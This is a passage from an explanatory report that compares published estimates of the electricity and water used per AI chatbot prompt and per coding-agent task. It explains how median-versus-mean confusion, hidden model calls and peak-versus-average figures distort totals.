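Only part of the 620-fold difference in electricity can be an error. If Google's median prompt became 33 times more efficient in a year, it used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, four months before the Post's article. Compared with that value, 140 Wh is either about 18 times too high or correct for a service that used 18 times as much electricity per prompt. Some of Google's 33-fold gain may also come from moving traffic to a smaller model. Elsworth and colleagues find the model that serves the median prompt and report that model's average energy, so such a move can lower the figure sharply without making the larger models any more efficient.

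The 7.9 Wh figure also suggests that GPT-4's energy use for an email was toward the upper end of Masley's corrected range of 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. The median Gemini prompt of the time would have used about 3 times as much energy as the email at the upper end, and 16 times as much at the lower end. The lower end is possible, and Masley uses it to estimate GPT-4's on-site water at 0.301 millilitres, which he notes is close to Google's 0.26. At 2.6 Wh, the same calculation gives 1.4 millilitres.

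The electricity factor includes the effect of reply length, which nobody outside Google can separate because the company has not published the length of its median reply. Adjusting for length makes little difference among the estimates that state one. Per 100 words, the GPT-3 estimate is 6 to 11 millilitres of water, the Mistral estimate is about 15 and the bottle estimate is 519.

### Whether to count water at power stations

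Critics of the companies' figures object that on-site water is the smaller part of the total. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard estimate that electricity generation accounts for about three quarters of the water used to operate 472 large US data centres, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies report* (Kitson, 2026) cites higher ratios of off-site to on-site water: 12 to one in the United States, from research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and 20 to one at Meta in 2024. On these figures, an estimate that leaves out power stations would miss between 75 and 95% of the water.

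*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes this omission in Google's estimate of 0.26 millilitres. Ren criticised Google's study more bluntly, telling The Verge that the company was "just hiding the critical information" (quoted in Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*).

Li and colleagues count both the water used at the data centre and the water used by the power stations that supply it, partly because judging a company only on its on-site water gives it an incentive to cut that figure even where doing so raises the total. For example, a data centre can switch to dry coolers, which evaporate no water but usually need more electricity. Its on-site figure would then fall to zero, but the power stations would consume more water, sometimes more than the data centre saved.

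Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of computing for decades, told Taft that he is increasingly convinced off-site water does not belong in a data centre's footprint, because people rarely count it for other industries. His view carries some weight because he co-wrote the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report on data centres, which Li and colleagues cite in support of including off-site water.

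Masley gives the example of a digital clock, which consumes a bottle of water every three days at 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, the Berkeley report's average for US electricity. Few people would describe a clock that way. Comparing a chatbot's full footprint with the tap water used by a household or a golf course counts off-site water only for the chatbot. Counting off-site water with electricity avoids this mismatch and separates demands on different rivers and aquifers, but a reader who sees only the water figure will then miss most of the consumption.

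Part of the off-site total is disputed. Li and colleagues include the extra water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Masley argues that this water would evaporate whether or not a data centre drew power from the dam. He estimates that it makes up roughly half of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour on the US grid. In Washington State, where dams supply about 65% of the electricity, excluding it would cut the estimate for a GPT-3 reply from 47.5 millilitres to about 5.5.

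That is a good argument about the effect of one more prompt, but Li and colleagues are working out how to divide a power system's water use among everyone who uses the system. For that purpose, a dam's customers can reasonably be assigned a share of the water that evaporates from its reservoir. The share is hard to set because many reservoirs also store drinking water, irrigate farms or control floods. Excluding all reservoir evaporation would reduce the Post's estimate from 517 to about 300 millilitres in the simpler calculation, and the estimate for a Gemini prompt, including off-site water, from 1 millilitre to about 0.6.

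Hydropower affects withdrawal figures far more than consumption figures. Excluding hydropower, US power generation withdraws about 44 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, 14 times what it consumes. Including the water that passes through hydroelectric dams raises withdrawal to 386 litres. Mistakenly using that rate instead of the consumption rate without hydropower would make an estimate of a prompt's off-site water more than 120 times too high.

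## How much electricity does one prompt use, and why do the answers differ?

Differences in estimated electricity per prompt explain most of the gap between the water estimates. Five estimates from 2025 range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh for an ordinary chatbot text prompt, but the groups used different methods and were not all estimating the same thing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a full calculation in February 2025. In May, *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the energy use of 30 models from how quickly they reply. Altman gave his figure of 0.34 Wh in June, in a blog post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Google's figure, from Elsworth and colleagues, followed in August. In September, a Microsoft team simulated a large service in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo,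 Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI published a newer figure in July 2026, in Nikita Ostrovsky's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

| Source and date | Model | Wh | Method | What it counts | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | calculation from model size and chip speed | servers, building overhead | "typical" reply of 500 tokens |
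| Jegham and colleagues, May 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.42 | response times | servers, building overhead | mean for a 300-token reply |
| Altman, June 2025 | ChatGPT | 0.34 | not stated | not stated | "average", undefined |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | Gemini | 0.24 | metering | servers, idle machines, building overhead | average of the model that serves the median prompt |
| Oviedo and colleagues, September 2025 | three open models | 0.31 | simulation | servers, building overhead | median |
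| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | free chatbots | 0.6 | not stated | inference and a share of the model's development | 100-word message |

The 2026 figure is twice Epoch AI's earlier one, but it also includes a share of the energy used for development. Ostrovsky does not report that share separately, so we cannot tell from the two figures whether replies now take more electricity.

### Epoch AI's calculation

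A model performs about two FLOP per token for every parameter it uses, so the calculation starts with the size of the model. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. Epoch AI had estimated 200 billion parameters, with a likely range of 100 to 400 billion. For this purpose it took the top of the range and assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active for each token, which gives 100 billion. For a reply of 500 tokens, or about 400 words:

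computation = 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP

Nvidia's H100 chip has a maximum speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 10%:

chip time = 10¹⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10) = 1.01 seconds

The chip alone is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the server and the building raises that to as much as 1,500 watts, and chips answering prompts draw about 70% of the maximum on average:

energy = 1.01 seconds × 1,500 watts × 0.70 ÷ 3,600 = 0.295 Wh

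A chip running at full speed and full power would need only 0.04 Wh. The second step in the calculation's appendix mistakenly divides 2 × 10¹⁴, rather than 10¹⁴, by the chip's speed. The 0.1 seconds it gives before adjusting for utilisation is correct for 10¹⁴, so the slip does not affect the result.

Utilisation is hard to know from outside, so Epoch AI supports its 10% estimate with market prices. An H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent. At full speed, generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size, would cost 22 cents in chip time. Companies charge $3.50 on average, about 16 times as much, which implies a utilisation of 6% if they make no profit.

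That 6% is a percentage of the chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, which is twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers used in the main calculation. The same evidence implies 13% of the 16-bit speed, so 10% is reasonable. Mistakenly using 6% in the main calculation would make the answer about twice as high as the prices imply.

### Changing the inputs

Epoch AI meant its inputs to err on the high side. The table shows how the 0.3 Wh estimate changes with different inputs. The last two rows are Epoch AI's own results, and the others follow from its formula.

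| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| reply of 269 tokens, the average in a large set of chats | 0.16 Wh |
| 50 billion active parameters, a quarter of Epoch AI's best guess for the total | 0.15 Wh |
| both of these changes | 0.08 Wh |
| 200 billion active parameters | 0.6 Wh |
| utilisation of 5% | 0.6 Wh |
| reply of 2,000 tokens | 1.2 Wh |
| input of 10,000 tokens, such as a long magazine article | about 2.5 Wh |
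| input of 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages | about 40 Wh |

The older, widely quoted figure of 3 Wh was based on an assumed reply of 2,000 tokens, which Epoch AI considers the main reason that figure was so much higher. With other combinations of assumptions, Epoch AI's estimates for a prompt with a short input range from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

Long inputs use more electricity because the model processes all of the text before it starts to reply. Running 10,000 input tokens through 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 20 times the computation for the reply. At 10% utilisation, that would use 5.9 Wh, more than twice Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI's lower figure implies that chips process input more efficiently than they generate output, which is plausible because they can process input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time.

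The model also relates every input token to every other, a process called attention, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. A tenfold increase in the input therefore raises the energy about 16 times, from 2.5 to 40 Wh. The 40 Wh figure may be too high, because OpenAI may have had a more efficient form of attention. Epoch AI did not know whether it did, but notes that Google already offered models that accept a million tokens or more, which almost certainly required one.

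### What Google measured

Elsworth and colleagues listed all the models behind the Gemini app, including those that only rank or route prompts, and identified the machines running each one. They recorded the machines' power and idle time, multiplied the energy used by the site's PUE, and divided each model's total by the number of prompts. They left out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

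The active AI chips use 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh. Processors, memory, idle machines and building overhead account for the rest, so the total is 1.7 times what the chips use. If Altman's 0.34 Wh covered only chips, the same ratio would make the total about 0.58 Wh.

A ratio like this cannot correct for how busy the machines are. Abderaouf Bahi uses the ratio to put the 134 published estimates in a database on a common boundary (Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*). He tested the conversion on Google's narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The result was 0.17 Wh, 28% below Google's complete figure. Benchmarks run on fully loaded machines will also understate the energy a real service uses, even after a boundary correction.

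Google's "median" is the average energy per prompt of the model that serves the median prompt, so other models can use far more energy without affecting the figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model serves 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh and another serves 40% at 3 Wh. The average over all prompts would be 1.3 Wh, but the published figure would be 0.24 Wh, and doubling the second model's energy use would not change it. Elsworth and colleagues report that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and they prefer the median because those prompts would otherwise dominate the figure for a typical user.

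### Estimating energy from speed

A server's energy use per token is its power divided by the number of tokens it generates per second for all users. Oviedo and colleagues took that token rate from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded H100 servers. They simulated 10,000 prompts for each model, varying the reply length, server power and PUE. Across three open models with more than 200 billion parameters each, the median energy per prompt was 0.31 Wh, for replies with a median length of 300 tokens. Half of the results were between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. At typical values for power and PUE, 0.31 Wh implies a server that generates about 2,300 tokens per second.

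Customers of a commercial service cannot see its combined speed and can only time their own replies. Jegham and colleagues put such timings, with assumptions about the server, into the same kind of bottom-up formula used for the invented assistant.

The estimate of 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o is based on the assumption that, for a large model, eight prompts share a server with eight chips. The server draws well below its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, so each prompt's share is about 650 watts. At that power, 0.42 Wh corresponds to a reply that takes about two seconds.

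The number of prompts sharing the server is a guess. Jegham and colleagues choose eight as a midpoint, arguing that services keep the number below 16 so that users do not have to wait. If 32 prompts shared the server and the reply still took two seconds, the estimate would fall to about 0.1 Wh.

A slow reply can also point to either higher or lower energy use. The chips may be old, the service may be congested, or the company may be saving money by serving many users at once, which lowers the energy per reply. GPT-4o mini is a smaller and much cheaper model than GPT-4o, but it replied more slowly. Jegham and colleagues concluded that it ran on older A100 chips and gave it the same 0.42 Wh estimate as GPT-4o. Epoch AI also noticed the slowness, but pointed out that slower replies can make a model cheaper to serve, which would suggest a lower energy estimate rather than a higher one.

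For a short prompt, the method gives 0.64 Wh for Llama 3 70B, 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 70B. The models are the same size and the assumed hardware is the same, so the 4.4-fold range comes from differences in response time.

Other researchers can measure the energy use of open models directly. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark designed to imitate commercial conditions, measures only the energy used by the chips. The last column shows its results multiplied by Google's ratio of 1.7 to approximate the total energy. All the replies are roughly 300 to 370 tokens long.

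| Model | Jegham and colleagues | Oviedo and colleagues | ML.ENERGY, chips only | ML.ENERGY, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 0.04 Wh | 0.07 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.99 Wh | 0.39 Wh | 0.21 Wh | 0.36 Wh |

The estimates from response times are 5 to 16 times as high as the others. They could be right for a lightly used service, since the simulation and the benchmark both assume busy servers. For a popular chatbot, busy servers are the better assumption.

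The largest gap is for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Jegham and colleagues estimate 23.8 Wh for a short prompt, and Oviedo and colleagues 0.63 Wh, a factor of 38. Much of this gap is probably due to the estimates covering different amounts of generated text per prompt. Jegham and colleagues' estimate rises only from 23.8 to 29.0 Wh when the visible answer grows from 300 to 1,000 tokens, so most of the time must pass before the answer begins. Oviedo and colleagues assume that the model writes only about 300 tokens in total. For replies with a median of 5,000 tokens, they estimate 10.6 Wh, which reduces the factor to 2.2.

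### Why the agreement near 0.3 Wh is weaker than it looks

Bahi describes the five 2025 figures as independent estimates that agree within a factor of 1.8. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, object that the figures from Google, Microsoft and Altman are different statistics, cover different work and come with different levels of disclosure.

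Choosing between an average and a median can change an estimate by as much as the whole spread between the five estimates. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary prompts would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.73 Wh each. That includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without it, the average is 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the median from the same simulation because a few long replies raise the average. If ChatGPT's prompts vary as much, Altman's average of 0.34 Wh would correspond to a median of about 0.19 Wh. His figure looks closest to Microsoft's only when his average is compared with Microsoft's median.

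Nobody outside OpenAI can say how Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh was derived. David Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed it as "a real number" but noted that a lot was missing. He also called it several orders of magnitude below most estimates in the media, but it is about one order of magnitude below the widely quoted 3 Wh.

All three outside estimates also assume H100 servers with a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both assume that the servers draw about 70% of that maximum, and both cite experiments by Patel and colleagues at Microsoft. If that percentage is wrong for ChatGPT, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

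Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh also depends on deliberately high inputs. With Epoch's own best guess for the model's size and the average reply length from real chats, the formula gives 0.08 Wh, about a quarter of Altman's figure. Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o, but their method gives 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, and measurements suggest that model uses less than a tenth of that. Their GPT-4o estimate may therefore agree with the other figures partly by luck.

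The agreement also appears only after Bahi narrows the comparison. His 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. He is right to set aside models that differ greatly in size. MIT Technology Review's figures for open models, which Willison quotes, are 114 joules (0.03 Wh) for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) for the one with 405 billion. The choice of boundary changes the estimate for a text prompt far less than that.

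Google's metering is the best evidence of the five, though it covers one company's product in one month. Together with the open-model measurements, it makes a few tenths of a watt-hour a credible figure for a short text prompt to a mainstream assistant in 2025. This evidence does not support using 0.3 Wh for every kind of prompt, or for late-2026 models.

### Uses that take ten times as much or more

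Ten times the common figure is about 3 Wh. Bahi's reference value for each kind of use is the median of the estimates he considers comparable.

| Use | Reference value | Compared with a short chat answer | Estimates behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 | 7 |
| one image | 1.2 Wh | 3.6 times | 3 |
| chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 8.5 times | 3 |
| reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 times | 10 |
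| very long input | 40 Wh | 120 times | 1 |
| one short video | 124 Wh | 360 times | 3 |
| one task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 440 times | 1 |

There is much less evidence for the rows below the first. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from Jegham and colleagues and depend on their assumptions about shared servers. The three estimates for video range from 4.3 to 944 Wh and are for open models. No company has published a measurement for a video from a leading commercial service.

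Whether a reasoning model's answer uses more than 3 Wh depends mostly on how much the model writes. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.9 Wh for replies of 5,000 tokens, 13 times their figure for ordinary replies. When Epoch AI put five questions to o1 and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, the models wrote only about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.84 Wh for a short prompt and 3.5 Wh with extended reasoning. Their highest estimate is 39 Wh, for OpenAI's o3 with an input of 10,000 tokens.

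Estimates at the top of this range tend to be repeated without the conditions they depend on. When Google published its figure of 0.24 Wh, Adele Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, compared it with an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's figure is a measured median, while the 40 Wh is an upper estimate.

Later research has built on a similar estimate. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing the emissions of AI agents, starts from an earlier study's estimate of 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens. It divides that energy between input and output according to OpenAI's prices for each to get the energy per token. Any error in the 33.8 Wh therefore carries over into the per-token figures.

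### Coding agents

A coding agent sends all the text it has accumulated back to the model at each step of a task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that such tasks use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds. Most of these tokens are text the model has already processed. The service caches the results of that processing, so rereading the tokens takes less energy than reading them the first time, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

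The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's Claude Code for *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them re-read from the cache. He assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a new input token, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices, and estimated a total of 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. When he varied the ratio from 1% to 25% and tried other published rates, the estimates ranged from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt.

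Fast Company's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reported this as a "median" of 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt. The figure is actually an average, and it should be in watt-hours, so the reported value is a thousand times too high. The same sentence also gives the figure as 600 times the energy of a chatbot query. Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh per query by 600 gives the correct value of about 150 Wh.

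The three sets of rates that Hausfather compared share some underlying sources, although he calls them independent. One set comes from Simon Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), which derived its energy per token from Epoch AI's work on chat prompts. Several of the assumptions are also based partly on prices, which reflect profit and competition as well as electricity.

Couch estimated that his median session used 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Workload explains almost all of this 15-fold difference, since Hausfather's sessions used about 17 times as many tokens. Dividing each estimate by the number of tokens used makes the two comparable.

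| Estimate | Tokens | Electricity | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| The Climate Brink, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting cached text | 0.99 billion | 250 kWh | 250 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, using EcoLogits | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |

The last two rows describe the same work. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks. EcoLogits, the free tool that also supplied energy values for the water estimates, counts only output tokens when it calculates the chips' energy. The paper's own model adds the work of reading cached text, which the chips repeat for every new token they write, and its estimate is 25 times higher.

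Their typical request had about 800 new input tokens, 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. They estimate that it uses 0.66 Wh if cached text takes no energy, 11.5 Wh if the language model only reads the cached text from memory, and 30.1 Wh if the model processes that text from scratch. In the middle case, cached text takes about 37% of the energy needed to process it as new, well above the 25% at the top of Hausfather's range.

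Neither estimate is based on direct measurements for texts this long. Vartziotis and colleagues' model reproduces measured energy to within 5 to 27% for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, but the texts in this study were hundreds of times longer. Vartziotis and colleagues also varied their assumptions, but this never closed the gap with EcoLogits. The engineer sent 994 prompts, so the two totals work out to roughly 250 and 10 Wh per prompt. Even the lower figure is about 30 times Altman's figure for a chat.

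The logs can introduce errors. Claude Code writes several lines for one reply and repeats the full token count on each. Hausfather counted each reply once, since adding up the lines would have inflated his total by a factor of about 2.2. His first estimate was still double what it should have been because Claude had included duplicate files, and he caught the mistake only because the numbers seemed too large. Vartziotis and colleagues found an undercount. When the agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the main log records only the second agent's last call, which understates the delegated tokens tenfold. Correcting this changed their energy estimate by only about 5%, because delegated work was a small part of the total.

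An agent can use less electricity than this. *AgentStop* (2026) reports measurements of small models running on consumer devices. A failed attempt at a coding task used about 3 Wh and could take 50 to 60 model calls and up to ten minutes. A failed attempt at answering a question with web searches used 0.35 Wh, about the same as Altman's figure for one ChatGPT query.

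## What goes wrong when averages, totals and time periods are mixed up?

An ordinary chat prompt uses a few tenths of a watt-hour, while a task for a coding agent can use hundreds of times as much. Multiplying a published median by the number of prompts can therefore give a total for a company or a country that is several times too low. The median describes a typical prompt and doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest tasks use.

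Suppose an office sends 1,000 prompts a day. Nine in ten are short questions that use 0.3 Wh each, and one in ten starts a long piece of research that uses 12 Wh:

short questions: 900 × 0.3 = 270 Wh

long research: 100 × 12 = 1,200 Wh

total: 1,470 Wh

The median is 0.3 Wh, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives 300 Wh, about a fifth of the total. The mean is 1.47 Wh, and multiplying it by the number of prompts always gives the right total, because the mean is the total divided by that number. But 1.47 Wh is a poor estimate for a typical prompt in this office, since it is almost five times what nine out of ten prompts use.

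Confusing the median with the mean can by itself cause a tenfold error when some prompts go to coding agents. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 150 Wh for a coding agent's task. If 2 prompts in every 100 are coding tasks and the rest are short chats, the mean is 3.3 Wh, about ten times the median.

### A model of Australian universities

In November 2026, Garland and Heneghan, who work at Griffith University in Australia, estimated the size of this error for a whole institution. Their model starts with the energy of a single request:

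energy = server power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × 1.31

The factor of 1.31 is Oviedo and colleagues' allowance for the rest of the service, such as spare machines. Garland and Heneghan represent commercial models with four stand-ins based on large open models, running on servers with Nvidia H200 chips. They compared the speeds their model predicted with 13 Nvidia benchmark results not used to tune it, and 12 agreed within a factor of two. This is good evidence about server speed, but it does not test the assumptions about what people ask.

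Those assumptions cover six kinds of task. Each has its own spread of lengths, including a few very long requests.

| Task | Assumed share of a university's prompts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| general chat | 20 to 40% | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| long document | 15 to 30% | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| code completion | 5 to 10% | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
| answer based on retrieved documents | 10 to 25% | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
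| reasoning | 12 to 25% | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| deep problem solving | 2 to 10% | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| all tasks, in a reference mix | | 0.297 Wh | 0.797 Wh |

In the reference mix, the mean electricity use per request is 2.7 times the median. The 10% of requests that use the most electricity account for 57.8% of the total, and the top 1% account for 22.6%.

To scale this up to a university with 20,000 students, the model multiplies the number of students and staff by the share who use AI in a given week, the messages each of them sends and the number of active weeks. It also adds the AI model calls that agents and other software make on their own. Garland and Heneghan ran the simulation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random, and averaged the results.

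For present use, they estimate 17.17 million messages a year and 17.3 MWh of electricity. Someone who multiplied the messages by the median would get much less:

17.17 million × 0.297 Wh = 5.1 MWh

17.3 ÷ 5.1 = 3.4

In a scenario for 2030, people send more messages and agents do much more of the work. The university sends 64.63 million messages and uses 287.4 MWh:

64.63 million × 0.297 Wh = 19.2 MWh

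287.4 ÷ 19.2 = 15

In a third scenario, a university already promotes AI in 2026 with licences and training, and the shortcut gives a total 5.7 times too low.

The amounts of electricity are small in all three scenarios. At the average US household's rate of use, 17.3 MWh would supply fewer than two homes for a year, and 287.4 MWh would supply 27. Garland and Heneghan put AI's share at around 0.1% of the indirect emissions that Australian universities now report, rising to about 1% in the 2030 scenario.

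### Skewed prompts and hidden model calls

Garland and Heneghan attribute the shortfall to the skewed distribution of energy across requests and to the extra model calls behind each visible prompt. The extra calls raise the total because there are more calls than messages and because the added calls tend to be larger. Readers can separate the effects using the totals Garland and Heneghan published.

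| Reason the shortcut is too low | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The median is lower than the mean | × 2.7 | × 2.7 |
| There are more model calls than messages | × 1.13 | × 2.17 |
| The average call uses more than the reference mean | × 1.12 | × 2.57 |
| Combined | × 3.4 | × 15 |

Today, most of the error comes from using the median. In the 2030 scenario, the number and size of the calls together contribute a factor of 5.6, twice as much as the skew. No single row reaches a factor of ten, so the factor of 15 appears only when the rows are multiplied together.

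The model's totals imply that a call answering a person's message uses about 0.9 Wh in 2030, while a call made by an agent or other software uses about 3 Wh. The difference comes largely from the text that agents carry over from earlier steps. Other research supports the assumption that agent calls use more energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) calculates the energy that a median coding-agent request to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, would use if a small open model handled it. The request contains about 68,000 input tokens and would use 13 times as much energy as a chat request, or 4.8 times as much if 63,000 of those tokens were cached.

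The size of a call also changes during a task. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that the measured energy per turn for agents on Nvidia's Blackwell chips generally rose as a session went on and text accumulated. Multiplying the energy of an early call by the number of calls would therefore underestimate the total. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, suggests measuring agents by energy per successful task, since a figure for the main call may leave out planning, checking and searching.

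For heavy users of agents, confusing prompts with model calls can produce a tenfold error by itself. Zeke Hausfather averaged 12 calls per prompt over eight weeks of coding, compared with 2.17 in the university scenario for 2030. Someone who divided his electricity use by the number of calls and labelled the result "per prompt" would get a figure 12 times too low.

In Garland and Heneghan's paper, the error from scaling up a median depends on whether the median is multiplied by visible messages or by all model calls. An introductory passage gives the error as a factor of two to six, but the summary gives 3.4 and 15. The calculation that comes closest to the lower range uses all model calls, and its result is too low by a factor of 3.0 for present use and 6.9 in 2030. But a university usually knows only how many messages its people send, so 3.4 and 15 are the relevant figures if it uses this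 shortcut.

### How far to trust the factors of 3.4 and 15

Both factors come from a model and depend on a mix of tasks that nobody has measured at a university. Using the paper's mean energy use for each task, the average is 0.61 Wh per prompt for the lightest mix that its ranges allow and 1.28 Wh for the heaviest. Deep problem solving alone adds 0.11 Wh to the average if it makes up 2% of prompts and 0.55 Wh if it makes up 10%.

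The number of messages has better support. For present use, the most likely value is 30 a week per active user, which lies between the roughly 26 implied by ChatGPT data and the 34 Virginia Tech reported in its own trial. The 2030 scenario uses 80, which Garland and Heneghan chose as a stress test. They took the rates of agent activity from general evidence about such systems rather than from university records.

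For present use, 90% of the simulated totals fall between 3.1 and 47.1 MWh, a 15-fold range. The model leaves out the electricity that search engines, databases and other tools use when an agent calls them, so the real total would be higher.

The 2030 scenario assumes that hardware and models become no more efficient. If efficiency improved eightfold, the low end of what Oviedo and colleagues consider possible, the university would use 35.9 MWh instead of 287.4. Multiplying the 2030 messages by the 2026 median would then give a result only 1.9 times too low, because the outdated median would be too high and would offset most of the error. With an up-to-date median, the result would still be 15 times too low.

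The skew is the best supported part of the argument. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation of ordinary prompts also gave a mean 1.8 times the median. Even within general chat, Garland and Heneghan's mean is 1.9 times the median.

### One hundred questions and a burrito

Garland and Heneghan apply their argument to an opinion article that Dunn and Zhao published in the Washington Post on 3 November 2026. Dunn and Zhao compare the electricity for a median query with that for one second of microwave use, and conclude that asking a chatbot 100 questions uses roughly as much electricity as heating a burrito.

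In Garland and Heneghan's model, multiplying the median energy per request by 100 gives 29.7 Wh, but the expected total for 100 requests from their reference mix is 79.7 Wh, or 2.7 times as much. With the extra calls and different task mix of a university today, 100 messages use about 101 Wh, or 3.4 times the median-based figure. In the 2030 scenario, they use about 445 Wh, or 15 times that figure.

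The criticism is right about the arithmetic, but whether it matters depends on the type of question. In the same model, 100 general chat questions use an average of 26 Wh, slightly less than the burrito. The comparison therefore holds for a student who asks 100 ordinary questions, but not for one who sends 100 messages that upload reports, ask for long chains of reasoning or run an agent.

### Typical sites and hot days

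Water use is skewed in the same way across data centres. The Ecologist's *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand* reports a survey by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, in which 64% of English sites used 10 million litres a year or less. techUK compares water use at two-thirds of sites to that of a medium-sized office building.

Six sites, however, account for 65% of the total, according to H2O Global News' *Data centre water use report calls for new reporting framework in England*. The whole sector uses about 1.88 million cubic metres a year, so the six average about 200 million litres each, at least 20 times as much as a typical site. Multiplying the typical site's use by the number of sites would miss nearly all the water the six largest use.

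Demand also varies from day to day, because data centres that evaporate water need the most water in hot weather. The Times reported in 2026 that demand from future British data centres would reach 42 million litres a day, up from 14 million at the time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced both numbers to Water UK, the water companies' trade association, which had given them as peak demand.

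| Water UK's estimate for data centres | Average day | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.6 million litres | 14 million litres |
| With three times the capacity in 2030 | 19.8 million litres | 42 million litres |

In both rows, the peak is 2.1 times the average. When Full Fact contacted The Times, the newspaper pointed to an earlier article that used the same numbers correctly. Water UK also estimated a peak of 77 million litres a day if all the new data centres were as wasteful as today's least efficient ones. Treating that peak as an ordinary day's use would overstate the 2030 row's average by a factor of 3.9.

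Peak demand is the right measure for some questions. A water company, for example, has to supply its customers on the hottest day. Digitalisation World's *Data centre study calls for new reporting framework to manage water use* lists peak-day demand among the main concerns for planners. Faversham House's *AI boom risks running Britain dry* (2026) correctly labels the 42 million litres as a peak and notes that it is twice the daily output of a reservoir under construction at Havant Thicket. On an average day, the same data centres would need slightly less than that reservoir's output, so a planner who looked only at the average would underestimate demand on a hot day.

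A comparison can also go wrong when the figure used for comparison is a peak. Affinity Water, which supplies an area west of London that has many data centres, told a parliamentary committee that some proposed sites had asked for up to 35 litres a second, equal to the peak demand of 3,500 homes. The Next Web's *Water UK says AI data centre plans ignore where the water comes from* converted this to 3 million litres a day, "roughly the daily consumption of 3,500 homes", which confuses the homes' peak demand with the amount they use in a day.

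That would mean each home uses about 860 litres per day. Water UK equates 6.6 million litres with the use of 20,000 homes, which is an average of 330 litres per home. At that rate, 3 million litres would supply about 9,100 homes. The article therefore made the requested supply look 2.6 times smaller than it was, whereas The Times had made future demand look 2.1 times larger.

Neither error comes close to a factor of ten, but an error for a single site could be that large. If a data centre in a cool climate evaporated water only on the 30 hottest days of the year, and used the same amount on each, its peak daily water use would be about 12 times its daily average for the year.

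### Days, years and carbon budgets

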